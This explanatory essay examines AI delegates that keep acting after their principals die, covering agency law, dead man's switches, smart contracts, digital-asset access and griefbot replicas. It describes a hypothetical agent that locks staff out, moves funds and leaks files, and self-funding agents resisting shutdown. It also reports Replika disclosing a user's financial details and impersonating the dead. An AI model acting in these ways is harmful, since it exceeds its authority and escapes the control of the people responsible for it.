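# AI delegates that outlive their principals and the problem of the dead hand

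## What happens to a delegate's authority when its principal dies?

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts for a particular person, its principal, in dealings with others. It may pay the principal's bills, answer their mail, trade, or bargain with people, firms and other AI systems. The principal can instruct, correct and dismiss it. Human agents have done such work for centuries, and the law that governs them assumes that both agent and principal are mortal. An AI delegate, however, can keep acting after its principal dies, spending and bargaining on instructions that nobody living can revise. This is a new form of an old problem that lawyers call the dead hand, in which the instructions of someone who has died control property or conduct.

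Suppose a woman has given a delegate access to her bank account, brokerage account and email. It pays her rent, buys shares when prices fall below a level she chose, and is negotiating with a contractor over a new roof. The day after she dies, the contractor offers a price below the maximum she set, and the delegate accepts. Two days later the market drops and the delegate buys shares. Neither the contractor nor the broker knows she is dead. Is her estate bound by the roofing contract?

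One such case is a matter for her heirs and the contractor, but the question becomes larger if most people live this way. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article on what the law and economics of agency can teach about AI, Kolt (2026) foresees AI agents handling everyday dealings between people. A resident's agent might take a complaint to the local council, and both sides of a business deal might leave parts of it to their agents. If this went far enough, it would produce a delegate-based order, a society in which people take part in economic and political life mainly through AI delegates.

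If AI systems come to do most of the trading, drafting and negotiating, a person without a delegate won't be able to read offers as fast as they arrive. A faithful delegate would work as fast as the other systems and have no stake of its own, so humans might keep their property and their say among a great many AIs. This argument for AI delegates assumes that the delegate is faithful and, less obviously, that there is someone for it to be faithful to.

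### Why death ends an agent's authority

American discussions of agency usually start with the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). A restatement is a summary of judge-made law written by lawyers, judges and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it. Under its definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents.

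An agent's authority depends on the principal's continuing consent. An agent has actual authority only if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the act done. The principal must also have the capacity at that time that she would need to act in person, meaning the legally recognised ability to understand and make the decision. A letter of instruction written last year is therefore only evidence of what the principal wants now. Someone who has died can no longer assent, correct the agent or act in person, so the agent's authority ends with the principal's death.

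Older courts applied this fairly strictly. Gross's *Revocation Of Broker's Authority* quotes the maxim "There can be no agent where there is no principal." In *Weber v. Bridgman* (New York, 1889), Hartwig used a power of attorney from Weber after Weber's death. The court treated the act as void even though Bridgman, who dealt with Hartwig, had no notice of the death. According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the Institute's previous restatement also held that death ended the agent's authority even without notice, subject to some exceptions. Acts the agent completed before the principal's death remain valid because, as a Michigan court explained in *In Re Capuzzi Estate* (2004), a completed act no longer requires the agent to exercise any authority. The rent that the delegate paid before Tuesday therefore stays paid, but the roof contract would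 fail under the old rule.

### Notice, and what it could mean for software

That rule was harsh on people who had done nothing wrong, and the current Restatement softens it. Death still terminates the agent's authority, but only when the agent has notice of the death, and the termination affects a third party only when the third party has notice too. Apparent authority can last longer. It exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for her, and it ends when that belief stops being reasonable.

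Several legislatures similarly make the effect of a principal's death depend on whether the agent knows of it. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, an agent with a durable power of attorney who acts in good faith and without actual knowledge of the death binds the principal's successors. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Principal and agent relationship*, when a member of the armed forces dies overseas, their agent's authority continues until the agent learns of the death.

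These rules cover the time between a principal's death and the agent learning of it, which is normally short. A human agent gets a call from the family or notices that letters go unanswered. Suppose an AI delegate sorts a dead woman's email and files the funeral director's invoice under bills. A human secretary who opened that invoice would have notice of her death, but it is much harder to settle whether the delegate does. Kolt, discussing an agent's duty to pass on what it knows or should know, finds it unclear how anyone would determine what an AI agent "knows" and calls this an open scientific question.

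A court could ask what a competent person would have concluded from the same messages, rather than whether the machine knew of the death. This looks like the better test, and the Restatement offers some support for it, since authority also ends when an agent should reasonably conclude from changed circumstances that the principal would no longer assent. But a delegate that receives only share prices would keep its authority forever under this test, because nothing it receives would indicate the death. Alternatively, a court could treat notice to the company that runs the delegate as notice to the delegate. The family could then send the company a death certificate, provided they know that the delegate exists.

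Good faith is a weak safeguard against a delegate that keeps acting after its principal dies. The NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that a national conference of law commissioners wrote for American states to adopt, defines good faith as "honesty in fact". Software that cannot check whether its principal is alive is never dishonest about it. Ohio's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* also lets an agent's authority continue however long ago the principal signed, unless the document provides otherwise. If courts extended to delegates a rule that protects an innocent human agent for a few days, it could protect a delegate's dealings for years.

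### Whether a delegate is an agent at all

Strictly speaking, these rules do not apply to an AI delegate. The uniform act defines an agent as a "person", which covers individuals, corporations, trusts, governments and other legal entities, but not software. Riedl and Desai add two practical differences in *AI Agents and the Law*. Unlike a program, a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control and faces damages or even criminal penalties for abusing the position.

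*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a later article by the same two scholars, one in computing and one in law, argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents. It instead treats the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, partly through engineering, and in particular through APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another's services. The article does not discuss the death of a principal, but its method extends easily to that case. The rule that death ends authority becomes a requirement to build into the system. A bank can refuse a dead customer's delegate at the API without determining what the delegate knows, although the bank must first learn of the death.

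Kolt relies more on the legal doctrine, which runs into a different problem when the principal dies. No instruction is complete, so agency law expects an agent to interpret its instructions and, in some circumstances, to ask the principal for clarification. Kolt mentions a proposal to train AI agents to remain uncertain about their principals' goals, because such agents are more likely to ask. A dead principal can't answer. Kolt also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with whose operation "we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started". Wiener was worried about machines too fast to stop, but a dead principal can't interfere however slowly the delegate acts.

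Riedl and Desai point out that computer science has mostly modelled the user and the agent and left out the third party, here the contractor, who in law has an interest in knowing who the principal is. When a delegate may outlive its principal, the contractor also needs some assurance that the principal is alive.

### Powers that survive, and people who take over

Some powers outlast the person who granted them. A borrower who pledges shares to a bank may give the bank a power to sell them if she defaults. This power, known as a power given as security, protects the bank, so it continues after her death for as long as the debt does. A personal delegate does not fit the exception, because it acts for its principal's benefit and has no claim of its own to protect. A bank might well use a delegate to exercise its power of sale, but that delegate's principal would be the bank, which still exists.

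The law has changed most on loss of capacity. At common law, an agent's authority lapsed when the principal became incapable, which was often when she most needed an agent. A durable power of attorney solves this by giving the agent authority that survives loss of capacity but ends at death. The commissioners made durability the default in the uniform act, assuming that most people prefer it to guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to manage their affairs. Even if a court appoints a guardian, the agent's authority continues until the court limits, suspends or ends it. The act's definition of incapacity also includes people who are missing, so an agent may lawfully keep acting for a principal nobody has heard from. According to an analysis for the Michigan Legislature (2023), 30 other states had a similar process.

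Even a durable power of attorney ends when the principal dies. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* lists the principal's death first among the terminating events. According to Alper's *What Happens to a Power of Attorney After Death?*, no drafting can extend the document past death in Florida. The executor then has legal authority over whatever is still in the dead person's name. Property with a named beneficiary, as many retirement accounts have, passes outside the estate. The executor's authority comes from the will and the probate court, not from the agent's mandate, and the job ends once the executor has collected the assets, paid the debts and distributed the rest.

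A trustee holds and manages property for others or for a purpose, on terms set by the person who created the trust (the settlor). The settlor has given up the property, and the trustee owes duties under those terms to the beneficiaries. The trustee's authority does not depend on the settlor's continuing consent, so it need not end when the settlor dies. Trusts are the main way the common law lets the dead direct property for long periods, and rules against perpetuities developed to limit how long.

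A delegate that keeps managing its principal's property after the principal dies is doing a trustee's job with only the authority it was given as an agent. Unlike a trustee, it doesn't hold title to the property, and no beneficiary can sue it for doing the job badly.

### What a running program can register

Consumer products of late 2026 already have some of the features that raise the problem. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September and opened them in December to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). A Dot keeps working when the user closes the chat, and the user's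 death would not switch off its computer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as taking on "ongoing responsibilities", such as catching a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal.

A Dot would probably not have bought the shares or committed its owner to the roof, at least under cautious settings. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service OpenAI added in November, requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the order and approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Keverenge also reports that proactive background research uses read-only tools, that users can write rules to block an action or require approval for it, and that users must always change passwords themselves.

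OpenAI built these checks for security and control, so they would stop a dead owner's purchases only as a side effect, and the company does not plan to keep them all. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the goal is for the agents to have more control over time. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Dots will also soon have their own email addresses. A contractor who gets prompt answers from a Dot is less likely to notice that its owner has stopped communicating.

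Unless a system requires the owner's fingerprint, little in it would register a death. A password or payment token shows that somebody once granted access, and it keeps working after the owner dies until it expires or somebody revokes it. The owner's silence is weak evidence of death, since people delegate so that they don't have to keep writing. News of a death reaches computer systems through people, such as a doctor who signs a certificate or a daughter who calls the bank. Each platform then applies its own rules for dead users, but an agent that runs on a blockchain may have no company behind it to notify. An unpaid subscription might shut a delegate down, but a delegate with access to the owner's bank account can keep paying it.

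Developers have had little reason to plan how an agent's work should end. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026), a software blog post on tianpan.co, complains that benchmarks and product launches highlight agents taking action, but nobody tests whether an agent deletes its own stale output six months later. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, compares neglected agents to space junk, "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten".

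### Three outcomes

When the principal dies, the delegate may stop acting. Agency law favors this, and it protects the estate from unsupervised acts. But then nobody pays the rent or monitors the investments until an executor has authority to act, which can take weeks.

The delegate may instead pass to a living successor, perhaps the executor or an heir, who can instruct, correct and dismiss it as the principal could. For that to work, someone has to prove the death and show who the successor is. Someone also has to decide how much of the principal's private correspondence the successor receives with the delegate.

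The delegate may instead keep following its old instructions, so that the dead hand operates through software. Some people will want this. A woman whose delegate pays for her disabled brother's care has good reason to want the payments to continue, and she could lawfully arrange that with a trust. But a delegate can continue even if nobody wanted it to, because stopping it or handing it over takes a deliberate step by a person, or by a designer who planned for the death. If nobody takes that step, the delegate carries on until the money or the access runs out.

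## Can software keep acting for someone who is gone?

A company that runs a delegate can shut it down once it hears that the customer has died. Some people who want their instructions to outlast them instead use a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers copy and update under common rules. Suppose the woman who supports her disabled brother puts $200,000 in digital currency on one, under a program that releases $2,000 a month to his carer. No company can close her account, but whether the payments continue after she dies depends on how such programs run and who can interfere with them.

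### How a smart contract runs

Her program would be a smart contract. On Ethereum, a blockchain built to run such programs, a smart contract is code and data stored at a fixed address, and it can hold money. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, compares it to a vending machine. Someone sends the address a transaction that calls one of the functions in the code. The computers on the network run that function and, if its conditions hold, update the balances. The sender pays a fee, called gas. The guide's sample contract sells cupcakes, and it rejects any buyer who sends less than one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake or asks for more cupcakes than remain.

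Someone, presumably the carer, has to send a transaction asking for each month's payment, because the contract doesn't start itself. The code then checks that a month has passed and releases the money. The woman's death makes no difference, because no line of the code refers to her.

A smart contract follows fixed rules and is far simpler than an AI delegate. Ethereum limits each contract to 24 kilobytes, which is too small for a large language model. A delegate that reads mail and changes its plans runs on servers outside the blockchain and uses the blockchain to hold money, pay people and keep records. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns that these services don't settle who is legally responsible or fix poor governance.

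### What "immutable" leaves open

Developers call smart contracts immutable because nobody can change the code once it is deployed at an address, but developers can still arrange to change what happens when people use a contract. *Upgrading smart contracts*, another guide on Ethereum's website, describes a common method that uses two contracts. The first, called a proxy, holds the money and passes every request to the second, which contains the rules. Whoever controls the upgrade function can point the proxy at a contract with new rules. That may be one person with a key, or a group in which, say, four of seven members must sign. Some developers add a timelock, a delay that lets users leave before a change takes effect.

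People seldom use this power. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, examined 57,118 open-source proxy contracts on Ethereum and found that developers had upgraded only 583, about 1%. But it matters who holds the key when somebody dies. If the woman holds the only key and tells nobody where it is, nobody can change her contract after she dies, whether or not she wanted that. If two cousins also hold keys, they can raise the payments when the cost of care goes up.

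A smart contract also cannot fetch data from outside the blockchain, so if the payments are to stop when the brother dies, a service called an oracle must report his death. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an oracle can guarantee where data came from, but not that it is correct. A mistaken entry in a death register would stop the carer's payments while the brother was still alive.

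The network as a whole can also override a contract, as Ethereum's did in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. An attacker exploited a bug that made it pay out money before updating the balance. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, puts the loss at roughly $60 million and says 5% of all ether ended up in a wallet the attacker controlled. The code had run as written, and under the ordinary rules nobody could take the money back.

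Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that no single entity, including the foundation, could decide whether to fork. Five days later most of the network switched to software that moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners, who ran the computers that added new entries to the ledger, had adopted the change. The technical record, Detrio's *EIP-779* (2017), calls it an "irregular state change". The new software reassigned the balances but kept the same rules for running programs. Dissenters kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, whose *Declaration of Independence* (2016) accused the majority of violating immutability and "the sanctity of the ledger". According to Sirer, the old chain is now worth far less than 1% of Ethereum.

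So enough living people acting together can overrule any contract. But they acted only after a theft threatened the whole network, and their intervention split it permanently, so nobody is going to fork Ethereum over one dead woman's payments to a carer.

### A timer that treats silence as death

The woman's payment contract runs whether or not she is alive. Someone who wants software to act because of a death usually relies on a dead man's switch. The *General FAQ* of Sarcophagus, a project that offers one, defines it as a mechanism that "triggers when the user fails to perform an action". Prost's *Inheritance and Blockchain* (2022) develops the idea from a time capsule, a contract that releases someone's money on a set date. Setting an early date and letting the owner keep postponing it works better than choosing one so distant that the owner is certain to be dead, because the heirs of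 a middle-aged crash victim might have to wait more than half a century for the distant date.

As an algorithm, the switch has four steps:

1. Start a timer.
2. Restart it whenever the owner sends a sign of life, such as a message signed with her private key.
3. If the timer runs out, begin a grace period, in which a sign of life still restarts the timer.
4. If the grace period also runs out, carry out the action.

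With a 30-day timer and a 14-day grace period, it might go like this:

| Date | The owner | The switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Signs in | Timer restarts |
| 5 March | Dies | Timer keeps running |
| 31 March | | Timer runs out, reminders go to her phone |
| 14 April | | Grace period ends, her son's key can now move her savings |

The son gets access 40 days after the death. Suppose instead that she fell into a coma on 5 March and wakes on 20 April. The right-hand column is the same, and her savings may be gone. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) points out that no choice of delay avoids this problem. A short delay can give away the assets of someone who is travelling or in hospital, and a long one holds up every genuine inheritance.

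People already use such switches. Liana, a Bitcoin wallet, has a recovery key that becomes valid only after a period of inactivity, and Nunchuk launched an inheritance service that works the same way at the end of 2025. Both leave the next decision to a living heir, who can wait, or return the money if the owner turns up. An agent that carries out the instructions itself is more dangerous. *Dead Man’s Switch Autonomous Agents*, an advocacy page by We Need API Liability, describes a hypothetical company founder who dies after giving an agent a seven-day switch. On the seventh day, the agent locks staff out of the company's systems, moves company funds into a frozen account and publishes confidential files. Even if the company recovered the funds, it could not make the files confidential again.

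### A delegate that starts work at death

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) takes the idea much further. It describes an AI delegate that begins when its principal dies and has no successor to hand over to. The project is speculative design, which means building a detailed piece of an imagined future to see how people respond to it. Visitors to its working website can draft a will, but nobody has activated one, and no agent acts for anyone who has died.

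An AI system first interviews the visitor at length. It asks what the agent may say and to whom, what the agent may spend, how long it should last and what may end it. It also asks about contradictions, such as when a visitor denies the agent money but gives it duties that cost money. Visitors can return over several weeks to revise the will and watch a simulation of their agent handling a grieving relative or an impostor.

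In the design, anyone willing to post a bond can report the principal's death. Evidence can come from registries, witnesses named in the will and the length of the principal's silence. Others have time to object, and an authenticated sign of life from the principal cancels the process. Once the finding of death is final, the instructions can no longer be changed, and the money passes to the agent rather than to an heir. The agent may move to newer AI models, but the will binds each of them like a constitution. Only a procedure the principal accepted in advance, such as a vote of descendants or a court's attestation, can end the arrangement.

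The agent may spend only the yield on its endowment. When the yield falls, it cuts back to memorial duties, then to keeping an archive, and finally goes dormant until somebody adds money.

Hu and Long raise a serious objection to their own design. Franz Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* exists because Brod refused. Hu and Long write that "a faithful agent would have lit the fire". A human executor can disobey an instruction that has become foolish or cruel, but their design deliberately prevents the agent from doing so.

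In early observations, one participant wanted the agent to look after their social media photos for ever and retouch the bad ones: "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." Another, from a background of Chinese ancestor veneration, wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren each year at Qingming, the tomb-sweeping festival. The grandchildren would send the agent cryptocurrency as an offering, and it would spend this on its own computing.

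For Buddhist participants, an agent that cannot stop conflicted with the doctrine of letting go. Some resolved this by telling the agent to keep giving and reciting sutras, so that the merit would reach whoever they were reborn as. Christian participants wrote rules letting the agent speak about them but never as them, though they were comfortable giving it endless charitable work. One asked whether an agent could atone for a person's wrong after their death by continuing to repay people.

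These observations are qualitative and rest largely on individual remarks. Hu and Long recruited participants by faith, and the interview imitates a sales consultation for a service that lasts forever, which may well encourage open-ended requests. The results therefore don't show how common such wishes are. They do show that even a modest request, such as one for nice photographs, can call for a delegate with no end date.

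### Could it run for ever?

A delegate that activates on proof of death and carries out an unchangeable will is still imaginary, but parts of it already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a design fiction about ownerless agents, describes Spore.fun, a real experiment that since 2024 has run AI agents that have their own wallets and issue tokens to pay for their upkeep. Hu and Long mention services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. But *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, finds that most existing work concerns agents that assist people, and lists agents that support themselves with their own blockchain revenue among the field's sparsest areas.

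Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain cannot die but can go bankrupt, and that it resumes when someone tops up its wallet. Allen and colleagues reject a common version of this claim, arguing that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking a human, but whoever operates its model or servers can still switch them off. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, agree that shutting down the host stops a self-funding agent however much money it has. An agent spread across many hosts would be harder to stop because no single operator could do it, but it would still need money, a working network, usable models and some way to reach property off the network.

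**Money for computing.** Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

over the same period. They mention one system that costs about a dollar an hour in certain configurations. Run without a break, that is $8,760 a year, and at a yield of 4% it would take an endowment of $219,000, before the agent had paid a carer anything. An agent that ran for one hour a day would need only about $9,100. Computing costs alone therefore wouldn't stop a well-funded delegate for a long time, provided that prices and yields hold.

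Whether an agent can live on its own earnings is less certain. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and they find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Agents have improved quickly since the research Qu and colleagues relied on. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the best agent scored 2.5% in 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3%. But the score measures the quality of the work, and an agent that does good work can still spend more than it earns.

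Hu and Long call a blockchain's immutability "a maintained accomplishment", which depends on people who write the software and run the computers. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, while other blockchains have failed repeatedly. Ethereum launched only in 2015, so nobody has seen how such a network fares over a century. A network could also shrink without stopping. A trust fund left on Ethereum Classic after the split would still carry out its instructions, but in a currency that most of the market had abandoned.

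**Replacement models.** Companies retire AI models, and a delegate that outlasts its model needs another, which may interpret the same instructions differently. If a will says to support "my family", a later model might include a stepchild whom the earlier one left out, and the person who wrote the will can no longer say which reading is right. Hu and Long leave this as an open problem. The delegate could keep an old open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, but the model's abilities would stay fixed as new kinds of fraud appeared, and somebody would still have to supply the hardware to run it.

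**Access to property off the network.** A blockchain can record that a delegate controls a house, but the land registry does not have to recognise that record. Qu and colleagues observe that agents have trouble using banks because they have no identity as a natural person. Hu and Fangting acknowledge that companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them. The dead woman's executor can also claim her money, even if the software holds the key. If nobody stepped in, her delegate could go on sending $2,000 a month to the carer's wallet for years. It could stop paying if the carer stopped turning up, but it could not sue the carer.

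## What becomes of a dead person's accounts, chat histories and likeness?

An executor who wants to stop a dead woman's delegate has to find it first. Its instructions, purchases and letters to the roofing contractor are records in her accounts, and companies hold most of these records. In most American states, some version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) determines who may see them.

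### Who may read her mail

The commissioners wanted executors and companies to follow the user's own wishes, so they ranked the places where she might have recorded them:

1. The company's own online tool for this purpose, provided she could change her choice there at any time.
2. Her will, trust, power of attorney or another record.
3. The company's terms of service.

If nothing else settles the matter, default rules normally give the executor a "catalogue" of the dead person's messages, which lists the people they corresponded with, their addresses and the times. The executor gets the text of the messages only if the dead person consented or a court orders it, because federal privacy law restricts what companies may disclose.

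Suppose the woman with the half-negotiated roofing job died. Her will makes her sister the executor and lets the sister read all her email. But two years earlier, the woman had used her email company's tool to leave her photos to a niece and her messages to nobody. Her choices in the tool override the will, so her sister can't read the messages. The sister sends the company a written request, a death certificate and proof of her appointment, and receives the catalogue of messages. It lists eleven messages to and from a roofing firm, four of them sent after the woman's death. The sister now knows that something is still writing to the firm, and she can call them.

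If the woman had never used the tool, her will would apply and her sister could read everything. If she had also left no will, her sister would get the catalogue unless the terms of service prohibited it, and would need a court order to get the text.

The Uniform Law Commission defends the ranking by arguing that a choice made in a tool is the clearest sign of what the user wanted for that account. That is fair if she thought about it, but she may have clicked through the settings in a minute, years before a lawyer drafted her will, and they still override the will. According to veda.ng, a technology blog, companies had fought an earlier version of the act that gave executors more access, and only Delaware enacted it.

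Companies have considerable discretion. They may give the executor a full login, partial access or just a copy of the data, and they may charge for it. They need not hand over anything the user deleted. They can also decline a request for "any email pertaining to financial matters", because somebody would have to sort the mailbox to answer it. An executor looking for a delegate would make that kind of request. If the company refuses, the executor has to go to court.

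Going to court over a dead person's accounts can take years. John Ajemian died in a bicycle accident in 2006 without a will, and his siblings asked Yahoo for his email. As veda.ng recounts, it took until 2017 for the highest court in Massachusetts to rule that federal law did not bar Yahoo from disclosing it to them.

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess, and rights a person can enforce in court, such as a debt. A bitcoin fits neither description well. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category. The Act leaves judges to decide which digital things qualify.

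English courts had already mostly accepted that an executor can collect a dead person's cryptocurrency and pass it on, and the UK act makes that more certain. But it gives the executor no right to read an email or a chat log. The American act covers electronic records but not the assets they describe, so an executor can use it to get online bank statements but needs other law to move the money.

### The tools that platforms offer

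Google, Apple and Facebook each let users plan for death, but their policies differ in almost every other way. The comparison below draws on Google's *About Inactive Account Manager*, on the Digital Death Directory's *Google*, a University of Manitoba guide, on veda.ng, and on van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou's (2025) survey of company practice in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*.

| | Google Inactive Account Manager | Apple Legacy Contact | Facebook memorialisation |
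|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | 3 to 18 months of inactivity | A death certificate and an access key | A report of the death |
| Who takes over | Up to 10 chosen people | One or more chosen people | A chosen legacy contact |
| What they can do | Download the data the user picked for them | Get photos, messages, notes, files and backups | Pin a post, change the photo, answer friend requests, delete the account |
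| What they can't do | See data from services the user didn't pick | Get saved passwords or payment details | Log in, read messages, remove friends |
| What happens to the account | Deletion, if the user chose it | It closes, and access to the data lasts three years | It stays up as a memorial |

Other companies offer less. Microsoft requires a court order before it gives access to an account, according to van Kempen and colleagues, who also report that X will deactivate a dead user's account but won't show anyone what was in it. GitHub, which hosts software code, comes closer to handing over something still in use, because a user can name a successor who can ask the company to transfer public code repositories.

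Google's tool is another dead man's switch. It detects inactivity using the user's last sign-ins, her recent activity, her use of Gmail and check-ins from her Android phone. A delegate that reads and answers her Gmail could produce some of these signals after she has died, and Google does not distinguish between the owner and software acting for her. If the delegate's activity counts, the timer keeps restarting, the niece never gets the photos, and the account never reaches the two years of inactivity after which Google may delete it. Apple's method avoids this problem because a person has to present a death certificate.

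### What AI companies do about dead users

Chat histories can reveal more than email, since people ask a chatbot about a rash or a failing marriage without writing to anyone they know. In December 2025, the technology site Ars Technica reviewed OpenAI's public pages and found no policy on users who had died. According to veda.ng, the issue arose in a lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate asked for the complete chats and said OpenAI refused.

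By late November 2026, OpenAI had added a section to *Deleting your ChatGPT account* on charges that continue after an account holder's death. A relative can cancel the subscription through an Apple or Google account they are authorised to manage. Otherwise, they can contact OpenAI's support staff, even without access to the dead person's email, to ask about the charge or request deletion of the account. The page gives relatives no way to read or inherit the chats. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that alerts a chosen person when a user may be at risk of self-harm, but that person isn't a legacy contact.

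Anthropic seems to offer even less. veda.ng reports that estate-planning writers who checked Anthropic's public documents in June 2026 found no procedure for bereavement or transfer. People use Google's assistant, Gemini, through an ordinary Google account, which the Inactive Account Manager covers. But veda.ng reports no mention of Gemini's stored memory among the items Google lists as shareable.

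Under the American act, the will applies where a company has no tool of its own, so a sentence in a will about chatbot histories could matter a good deal. Without one, access may depend on whether a chat with an AI system counts as a "communication", which courts could reasonably decide either way. An executor needs the dead person's consent or a court order to read communications, but gets other stored records, such as spreadsheets, by default. veda.ng assumes that chats are communications. The commissioners' comments describe communications "between private parties", and in 2015 the commissioners were presumably thinking of people writing to people.

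Asking the chatbot does not help much. Van Kempen and colleagues set up six accounts, three with ChatGPT and three with Replika, a companion chatbot, and gave them invented personal details, including a mock credit card number. A day later they posed as the owner planning for death, and then as a friend of an owner who had died. ChatGPT referred transfer requests to the company, refused to reveal the details and declined to impersonate the dead friend, but it indicated that the friend could have the chat history deleted without proof of death. Replika disclosed personal and financial details and agreed to impersonate the dead person. The test was very small, and both products have changed since 2025.

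### Stored data and running agents

All these rules were written for stored data and fit a running agent badly. The American act's definition of information includes "computer programs" and "software", so a delegate's code and instructions could count as a digital asset. The sister could then ask for a copy and read what the delegate was told to do. But the Uniform Law Commission comments that access to an asset does not give a fiduciary ownership of it or the right to carry out transactions with it. If the company gives her a full login, she may be able to give the delegate new orders without any clear authority to do so.

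She can also ask the company to close the account, which would probably stop a delegate that the company hosts. The model text suggests a deadline of 60 days for the company to comply, and the delegate could buy a lot of shares in that time. Closing an account also doesn't necessarily end what somebody started from it. OpenAI warns that deleting an account may leave advertising campaigns running and accruing charges, and that it does not cancel a subscription billed through Apple. If the delegate has placed orders and set up payments with a dozen other firms, the sister would have to make a separate request to each.

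None of these rules requires a company to pause a user's agent after learning that the user has died. Such a rule would be simple to write, and pausing the agent would do less damage than deleting it, because the executor may need the agent's records to find out what it has promised.

### How to build a replica

A company or a relative can also use the records that an executor struggles to get, such as letters, text messages and recordings, to build a replica. A replica is an AI system that imitates the speech, voice or appearance of a particular person.

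Some people supply the material for an AI version of themselves. Michael Bommer, a German entrepreneur, had terminal cancer when his wife told him she would miss being able to ask him questions. Fortune (2024) reports that he and a friend who ran the company Eternos built an interactive AI version of him within two months. In other cases, the dead person has no say. After Roman Mazurenko died in an accident, his friend Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on his text messages and released the result to the public. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) notes that his friends and family had mixed reactions.

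A dead person's writings can be turned into a chatbot in several ways. The most cautious is retrieval, in which the system searches the person's own words and repeats the passage that fits best. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his father Fred, "Fredbot", replies only with exact quotations from what Fred left behind. It can't invent statements for him, but it also can't discuss anything he never wrote about. A builder can instead give a general language model a description of the person and tell it to answer in character. A third method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on the person's messages until it picks up their habits of speech. A builder can add a cloned voice or an animated face to any of these.

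A general model can imitate a dead person from very little material. For *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, by then an old model, a short account of a dead relative's personality and way of talking, and edited the replies only lightly. One participant said, "it felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa."

The business of selling AI replicas of the dead is growing, although nobody seems to have a good count. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* cites a report in *Nature* that more than half a dozen platforms sell these replicas ready-made, and that their developers say they have millions of users.

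### Speaking as the dead, or about them

Morris and Brubaker call a replica of a dead person a generative ghost if it can produce new material rather than only replay old material. They set out seven choices that a designer has to make:

| Dimension | The choice |
|---|---|
| Provenance | The person builds or authorises it, or somebody else does |
| Deployment | It starts work before the death, or only afterwards |
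| Anthropomorphism | It speaks as the dead person, or about them |
| Multiplicity | One ghost, or several for different audiences |
| Cutoff date | It stays as the person was, or it evolves |
| Embodiment | A chatbot, or a robot or avatar |
| Representee | A human being, or an animal such as a pet |

Morris and Brubaker illustrate the importance of the cutoff date with parents who make a replica of a dead child. A fixed replica remains a small child as the parents grow old, while an evolving one can grow up into somebody who never existed. A replica of an adult raises the same difficulty in a less obvious way. If asked in 2050 about a grandchild's marriage, a fixed replica would apply its owner's views from 2026, while an evolving one would produce opinions she never held. Whether either could predict what she would have said is a separate, empirical question.

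Morris and Brubaker suspect that mourners are more likely to believe a ghost really is the dead person if it speaks as "I", and that one that talks about the person ("your grandfather loved the sea") should keep some distance. Manning and colleagues tried both versions on 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50. Each participant chatted with each version for about 20 minutes, in random order, and then gave an interview. A researcher passed messages to and from the model by hand, so replies took 60 to 90 seconds.

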